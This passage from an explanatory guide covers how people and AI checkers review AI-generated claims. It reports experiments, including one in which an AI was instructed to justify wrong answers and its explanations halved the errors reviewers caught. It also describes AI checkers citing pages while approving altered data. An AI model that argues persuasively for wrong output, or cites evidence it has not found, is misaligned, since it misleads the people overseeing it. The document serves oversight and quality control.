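Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, tested a task much closer to checking claims against a source. They asked 162 members of the US public to mark 15 answers as correct or incorrect. An AI had supposedly extracted the answers from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. The answers covered the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

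The AI had extracted everything correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers as well. About 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

Each person had one of three aids, with 54 people per group:

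- **The full article**, as a PDF that people could search.
- **Retrieved passages**, the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as closest to the answer.
- **An AI explanation** of the answer. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The AI's instructions actually told it to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one.

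People with passages or explanations couldn't open the full article. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published figures:

| Result | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a right judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
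| Wrong answers caught (derived) | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |

Irons and colleagues show the share of wrong answers caught only in a graph, but it can be calculated from acceptance and accuracy. Accepting a right answer adds equally to both, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the wrong answers that people caught, which count toward accuracy, minus the wrong answers they accepted, which count toward acceptance. If w is the share of answers that are wrong and h is the share of those that people catch:

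accuracy − acceptance = wh − w(1 − h)

h = (accuracy − acceptance + w) / 2w

For the AI explanation, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.405, or about 40%. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. A share of 28% or 32% would change the three catch rates by about two points at most. Irons and colleagues also report directly that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group.

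Overall accuracy almost concealed this, because people with explanations made up for missed errors by accepting nearly every right answer. The differences between 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% could be chance. At the same rates of missed errors and mistaken rejections, reviewers checking 100 answers with 30 errors would miss about 18 errors with explanations, 8 with the full article and 6 with passages. They would also reject about 1 right answer with explanations, 6 with the article and 11 with passages. A mistaken rejection usually leads to another look at the source, while a missed error reaches the reader.

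The people who missed the most errors were about as confident as the others, with average confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Those with explanations also trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group.

The aid mattered most for complex answers. For locations and technologies, it made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. The passage group was also somewhat less accurate than the article group, but that difference could be due to chance. This comparison was exploratory, so it should be repeated. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes a similar pattern, that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to check.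 A reviewer could reasonably use retrieved passages for a date or a place, and open the whole document for a summary or a causal claim.

The results may not apply to professional reviewers. The participants were laypeople with no stake in the dataset, and the articles were written for the public. An expert might resist a bad explanation better, and an explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might mislead people less. But the researchers excluded articles for which people hadn't opened the aid, so catch rates could be lower in an ordinary review, where some people don't open it.

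### Warnings and accuracy cues

The simplest measure, a general warning that AI makes mistakes, seems to be the least effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers. In one, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Citing sources and describing where a particular system tends to fail both worked better. A warning such as "This tool often drops the time period from a result" is therefore probably more useful to a reviewer than "check important information".

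*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific cues in a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians evaluated six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light color for each case, based on the average of ratings from three language models.

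The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is encouraging, but the true gain could be small. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang found no reliable gain in accuracy when they showed laypeople an AI's confidence in its medical answers, so the type of cue or the user's expertise may matter.

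The three models behind a traffic-light rating can also make the same mistake, and a green light would then discourage reviewers from checking a claim that needed it. Reviewers can reasonably use such ratings to decide which claims to check first, but not to decide whether a claim is correct.

### Changing how reviewers work

Reviewers can open the source, judge the claim and write down their verdict before seeing a verdict or explanation from an AI checker or a colleague. The dermatology study provides some evidence that this reduces deference, but none that it improves final accuracy.

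Judging first may also have a drawback, because people can get attached to their own mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, although the trial didn't test this. A reviewer whose verdict differs from the AI's should reopen the source before deciding which is right.

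The next measure is to require reviewers to copy a passage from the source, with its page or section, for every claim they mark "supported". A reviewer who hasn't opened the source can't do this unless the AI provides the passage. The CSIRO experiment is only indirect evidence for this measure, because its participants received passages and didn't have to find or copy any. Reviewers should find the passage themselves where they can, because software that searches for words from the claim may miss a limitation elsewhere in the document. A reviewer could still paste a passage without reading it, but a second person can spot that quickly when the passage and the claim are side by side.

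Every claim should start as "not checked" and stay that way until a reviewer changes it. If the form starts with "supported", or has a button that approves everything, claims nobody checked can look the same as claims someone did. The argument for this rule is logical and doesn't rest on the experiments above. The rule can backfire if a manager insists that no claim remain "not checked" by a deadline, because that gives reviewers a reason to approve the last ones unread.

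For claims that could do serious harm, a second reader should reach a verdict without seeing the first reader's. The evidence for this is only suggestive. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, judges agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its verdict, but they judged different topics in the two conditions.

The CSIRO catch rates help show why the second reader also needs the source. If two people with the full article each catch 74% of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 1 − 0.26² = 93%. Two people who each catch 40% because they rely on AI explanations would together catch about 64%, fewer than one person with the full article. Real pairs will do worse, because two readers tend to miss the same errors.

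Limiting the number of claims in a batch should help reviewers stay attentive. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The evidence from chatbot users is mixed. Yazan and colleagues found that over just six questions, people became less likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message, but no less likely to open other web pages. Neither finding shows what the limit should be, but 20 claims is a reasonable starting point, since checking them takes an hour at three minutes each. A team can then adjust the limit by checking whether reviewers miss more planted errors late in a batch.

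### The completed record for the exercise output

The record should identify the output, the AI tool and its version, the reviewers, the date and the saved copies of the sources. Suppose a second reader has independently judged C2, C4 and C5, the claims that matter most to a hospital's decision:

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence | Second reader | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: The trial included 240 older adults | Supported | Trial report: "240 adults over 65" | Not used | Keep |
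| C2: The programme cut falls by 25% | Partly supported | Trial report: 30 of 120 people fell, compared with 40 of 120; interval from -3.1 to 19.8 points; the programme "may" help | First chose "contradicted", then agreed on "partly supported" | Give both percentages, the 12-month period and the uncertainty |
| C3: It works by improving balance | Not found in the source | Trial report: the researchers did not measure balance | Not used | Rewrite as a labeled inference |
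| C4: A 2024 trial confirmed the result | Not found in the source | The DOI opens a paper on hip surgery; no match in a scholarly index, a general search, the journal's 2024 issues or trial registries | Same verdict | Remove unless someone supplies the paper |
| C5: Hospitals should adopt the programme | Not found in the source | The trial report makes no such recommendation; evidence is missing on benefits, on harms compared with benefits, and on costs | Same verdict | Replace with a labeled inference that this trial alone is too weak a reason |

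The record keeps the second reader's first verdict on C2, because deleting it would make the two readers seem to have agreed from the start. Below the table, the reviewer lists the important omission, which is that nine people were injured while exercising. The reviewer then lists the work that nobody has done:

> The reviewer did not check whether other trials of similar programmes found a benefit or harm, how serious the falls and injuries were, or what the programme costs.

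The sign-off can be short:

> The reviewer named here opened the sources or ran the searches listed for C1 to C5, and judged each claim before seeing anyone else's verdict. The items marked "not checked" remain unchecked.

A signature under this statement should mean that a particular person did the work in the record and can explain each verdict. It should not mean that the output is true, since the reviewer has confirmed, for instance, that the trial report describes 240 adults but hasn't counted the patients. Nor should it mean that the hospital ought to adopt the programme, or that the AI tool is reliable enough for reviewers to skip the next review.

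The signature should also apply to only one version of the text. If someone edits C2 after the review, the new wording goes back to "not checked", even if the edit looks minor. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces", for example, undoes the correction. A manager who signs to release the document is separately deciding to accept the remaining uncertainty. That signature doesn't count as a second reading unless the manager has also opened the evidence.

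These distinctions can matter legally. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have treated invented citations in lawyers' filings as a professional failure to check them, not as an excusable error by the tool. They also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A vague "reviewed by" line may therefore leave someone answerable for claims they never read.

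Sánchez cites related advice for doctors from an opinion article on professional ethics. Doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation on grounds other than that the AI made it, and should write those grounds down. The evidence column in the record lists the grounds for each claim. A reviewer who had time to check only C2 and C4 could still sign an honest record by marking the other three claims "not checked" and changing the sign-off to match.

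## Measuring what a review misses

To estimate how many errors a review missed, we need its catch rate, which is the share of the errors present that it finds. If a review finds 45 errors at a catch rate of 90%, about 50 were present and it missed about 5. At 40%, roughly the rate for people who relied on AI explanations in the CSIRO experiment, about 112 were present and it missed about 67. A control chart of errors found has the same limitation.

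### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to hide known errors in the review material. Suppose a team plants 40 and its reviewers find 30 of them, a catch rate of 75%. In the same batch they find 45 genuine errors. If they catch genuine errors at the same rate:

errors present = 45 / 0.75 = 60, so about 15 are still there

The 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 40 is about 60% to 86%. This implies about 52 to 75 genuine errors, of which the review missed about 7 to 30.

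The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones, but planted errors are often easier to find. Nguyen and Bagci rewrote six claims in an AI-written paper to go beyond the evidence. Their AI checker flagged all six in each of three runs, compared with three of the five genuine overclaims in the audit described earlier.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on both planted and natural errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 8% of the answers in which another model had planted a fabrication, but 41% of those with fabrications that arose naturally. If a team found 59 natural fabrications and assumed the 92% catch rate from the planted ones, it would estimate 64 in total, when the true number was about 100. Part of the gap may come from labeling, since the natural set also counts subjective overclaims as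 fabrications. When the error contradicted a known fact, GPT-6 Sol did worse on the planted cases, missing 28% of them and 17% of the natural ones.

It is therefore best to model planted errors on real ones that earlier reviews missed. A team without a record of these can start from the error types in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). These include a number in the abstract that doesn't match the results, a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, "performs comparably" strengthened to "consistently surpasses", and a reversed conclusion. The planted errors should also include omissions.

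Someone has to confirm that each planted error is actually an error. *Delulu* (2026), a test of AI-written code, began with about 40,000 pairs of correct and supposedly faulty code, and some of the supposedly faulty code was probably valid. A reviewer who rightly accepts valid code labelled as faulty is scored as missing an error, so the measured catch rate is too low. The team also needs a list of every planted error so that it can remove them all before anyone uses the output.

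### Comparing two readers

A team can also estimate the total without planting anything. Suppose two people check the same claims without seeing each other's verdicts. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reader therefore found 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If that reader also found 60% of all the errors:

errors present = 24 / 0.60 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about 4 escaped both.

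Ecologists use the same method to count animals from two rounds of trapping, and software engineers have long used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version known as the Chapman estimate, which behaves better when the lists are short:

(30 + 1) × (24 + 1) / (18 + 1) − 1 = 39.8

Its 95% interval extends to about 45, so the two readers may have missed as many as nine errors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the calculation needs separate counts of what each reader found alone and what both found. A team that merges the two lists and discards the originals can't do this calculation.

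The method assumes that one reader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the output also contained 20 errors that neither reader could recognize. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 40, but the readers would have missed 24 errors instead of 4. Since people tend to overlook the same things, the estimate is usually too low.

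False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 6 of the first reader's 30 "errors" were correct claims that the second reader had rightly passed, each reader would have found 24 real errors, with 18 in common, and the estimate would fall to 32. The team should therefore check every flagged claim against the evidence before calculating the estimate. It should also check that two readers who flagged the same sentence found the same fault.

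### When a sample contains no errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen claims and finds nothing wrong. If 3% of all the claims were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty:

0.97<sup>100</sup> = 0.048

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 100 claims, they can rule out error rates much above 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not 3% itself. A collection of 5,000 claims could therefore still contain 150 errors. The upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes a sample of 300 claims with no errors.

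The 3% limit assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 75% of errors, the limit rises to 4%. The limit also assumes that errors occur independently, so a hundred claims from five outputs are weaker evidence than a hundred claims from a hundred outputs.

A limit for the whole collection doesn't carry over to its parts. If only ten of the 100 claims came from tables, as many as a quarter of all the claims from tables could be wrong.

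### A published validation of AI labels

In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) checked AI labels in a way other teams could copy. They used GPT-4o-mini to list the information sources, topics and methods in thousands of reports by stock analysts. They wanted to know whether reports that cited FactSet, a financial data platform, became richer after FactSet added an AI tool in December 2023. If the model labeled some groups of reports less accurately than others, it could create a false difference between them.

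They drew 200 segments of the reports at random and had two students independently compare the model's labels with the text. The students counted missing items as well as wrong ones. Two segments dropped out because the model had returned nothing for them. A segment passed only if both students found it entirely correct. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages:

| Segments | Number | Entirely correct |
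|---|---|---|
| All | 198 | 73.2% |
| From 2023 | 126 | 70.6% |
| From 2024 | 72 | 77.8% |
| From reports citing FactSet | 68 | 72.1% |
| From other reports | 130 | 73.8% |

One mistake was enough to fail a segment, so the error rates for single items were much lower, at 2.8% for sources, 10.8% for topics and 8.7% for methods.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between years (p = 0.28) or platforms (p = 0.79), and Xue and colleagues conclude that it does not appear to vary with either. But the sample could reliably detect only large differences. With groups of 126 and 72, a true gap would have to be about 18 percentage points to reach significance four times out of five. The 95% interval for the change between years runs from about 5 points worse to 20 points better. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 300 segments in each group.

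The study's main result also depends on FactSet reports from after the AI tool arrived, a combination the check didn't test. If the 198 segments were spread evenly, only about 25 came from 2024 reports that cited FactSet.

One student found fault with 41 of the 198 segments and the other with 16, but only 4 segments were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 3, and Cohen's kappa is 0.03. The simple two-reader formula estimates 41 × 16 / 4 = 164 faulty segments, which is hard to believe. More likely, many of the objections were judgment calls. For example, one student thought the topic "COVID impact" belonged under the wider economy, not the firm.

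Xue and colleagues call the 73% conservative because one student's objection was enough to fail a segment. That is reasonable if most objections were debatable, but the true figure could be lower, since a mistake that both students missed counted as correct. The students also saw the model's labels while judging, which may have made missing items harder to notice. A team that copies the design could have its students practice on a separate batch first, plant errors to measure how many they catch, and bring in a third person to settle disagreements, as Hirsch and colleagues did when they tested their AI judge.

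### How AI checkers reach a verdict

An AI checker is only one more reader, with a catch rate and false alarms that a team has to measure.

One common design uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities: that the passage supports the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a checker of this type. A language model first splits the output into claims. The program then divides the source into halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and compares each claim with all of these pieces and with the whole source, up to 31 comparisons per claim. The claim's score is:

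highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

Suppose one passage supports a claim with probability 0.90, and the highest probability of contradiction from any passage is 0.10. The score is 0.80, and the claim looks sound. If another passage contradicts the claim with probability 0.95, the score falls to −0.05 and the program flags the whole output. If every passage is neutral, as might happen with the claim that the exercise programme works by improving balance, the score is close to zero and the claim counts as unsupported.

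The two probabilities can come from different passages, which lets the checker find a contradiction far from the supporting text. This could also cause false alarms, for instance if the second passage describes a different group of patients.

The other common design is a model judge, a general language model that receives the source, the claim and instructions, then writes a verdict. It can follow detailed rules, such as how to treat a missing qualifier, but it costs more to run. Some companies now sell "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation.

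### How often AI checkers are wrong

Liu and colleagues gave several checkers 2,675 AI answers together with their sources. People had already marked the content that the sources contradicted or did not support. GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity got the same overall score, 82.7%, which averages the share of faulty answers caught and the share of sound answers passed. But they made opposite mistakes. The last three rows apply their rates to an invented batch of 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty:

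| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity's decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers missed | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Sound answers flagged | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Faulty answers missed, out of 50 | 3 | 16 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 950 | 274 | 30 |
| Answers nobody reads if people read only the flagged ones | 679 | 936 |

A team should therefore ask for both error rates, since one accuracy figure can't show which kind of mistake a checker makes.

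An error is harder to catch when it is the only one in an answer. Perplexity's model flagged 96% of the answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol flagged 91% of the single-error answers. A checker tested on very bad outputs may therefore do worse on good ones, where any problem is usually a single mistake.

Checkers also catch contradicted claims more often than claims that the source does not address. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 claims about them. On average, the models marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. Across both kinds of claim, this error rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to help prepare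 the claims, which may have improved its score.

A checker that gives a page number hasn't necessarily found the evidence there. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately added errors to a table of data taken from ten documents. The model they used as a checker approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells altered by swapping rows or columns, and gave page numbers for those entries. Current models may do better, but a reviewer can test this quickly by opening a few of the cited pages.

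### Blind spots that models share

Adding more checkers helps less than their separate error rates suggest. If the seven models in Demir and Canbaz's test had made their mistakes independently, about 50 claims would have been misjudged by at least three of them. The actual number was 290, and all seven models misjudged eight claims, when the expected number was practically zero.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap when models scored texts against written criteria. They examined the verdicts on which a decision model called Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human ratings. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of the human ratings may be wrong, which would exaggerate the overlap. Even so, sending Jev's uncertain verdicts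 to a second model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Overlapping errors matter most between the checker and the model that wrote the text, because the checker may accept the mistakes that model tends to make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or basic design, and also when both are accurate. A checker from another company is therefore a better choice than the model that wrote the text, but the advantage may shrink as models improve.

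A checker's own memory is another source of shared errors. One of Demir and Canbaz's claims described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the traffic law, but most of the models marked the claim as supported, presumably because they had learned what that law covers. A lawyer might call the claim a fair paraphrase, but relying on memory is more serious when it leads a checker to accept a familiar fact that the cited source doesn't contain, or to reject a faithful answer, as GPT-4o did with the toothache advice.

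In that study, Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with people's on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.90 between the people themselves. A team can measure how much a checker relies on memory by planting statements that are true but absent from the source and counting how many the checker accepts.

### Ordering the queue or clearing claims unread

Reviewers can use a checker to choose which claims to read first or to skip some claims entirely. Choosing the order is much safer, because an error the checker misses only moves down the queue.

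*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested the first use on translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. A panel of models scored AI translations for likely errors without seeing a human translation. Reading the 10% scored as riskiest would have found 81.6% of the major errors, whereas reading 10% at random would find about 10%. Other models had judged which translations contained major errors, so the 81.6% partly measures agreement between models. When Metzger compared the methods tested with personal judgments on 500 items, the panel's scores also matched best. The panel had to be stronger than the translating models, since a panel of similar strength did clearly worse.

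The same result also means that a team who stopped reading after the first 10% would leave about 18% of the major errors in unchecked translations. A team that orders its queue this way can keep reading until its time runs out and mark the rest "not checked".

False alarms have a cost in either case. Nguyen and Bagci ran an automated number checker on papers that people had already audited. It flagged the one number that was really wrong, along with 157 of the 528 correct ones. At three minutes per flag, a reviewer would spend:

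158 × 3 minutes = 7.9 hours to find one error

Most of the false alarms involved numbers that had no entry in the answer key. After the researchers moved those to a separate list for people to review and made the checker read more of the tables, it flagged 47 correct numbers and still caught the wrong one. Reviewing those 48 flags would take 2.4 hours, compared with about 26 hours to check all 529 numbers by hand. Even the first version would save time if it missed no errors. But there was only one error to catch, so catching it is compatible with almost any catch rate. A reviewer who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may also dismiss the real error.

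If a team has to let a checker clear some claims that no person reads, it should regularly have a person judge a random sample of them without seeing the checker's verdict or explanation, since explanations can lead people to miss errors. Suppose the person checks 100 of 5,000 cleared claims and finds no errors, and is known to catch 75% of planted errors. Up to 4% of the cleared claims, or 200, could still be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the claims are for. A team that can't accept it needs to check a larger sample or read more of the claims itself instead of leaving them to the checker.
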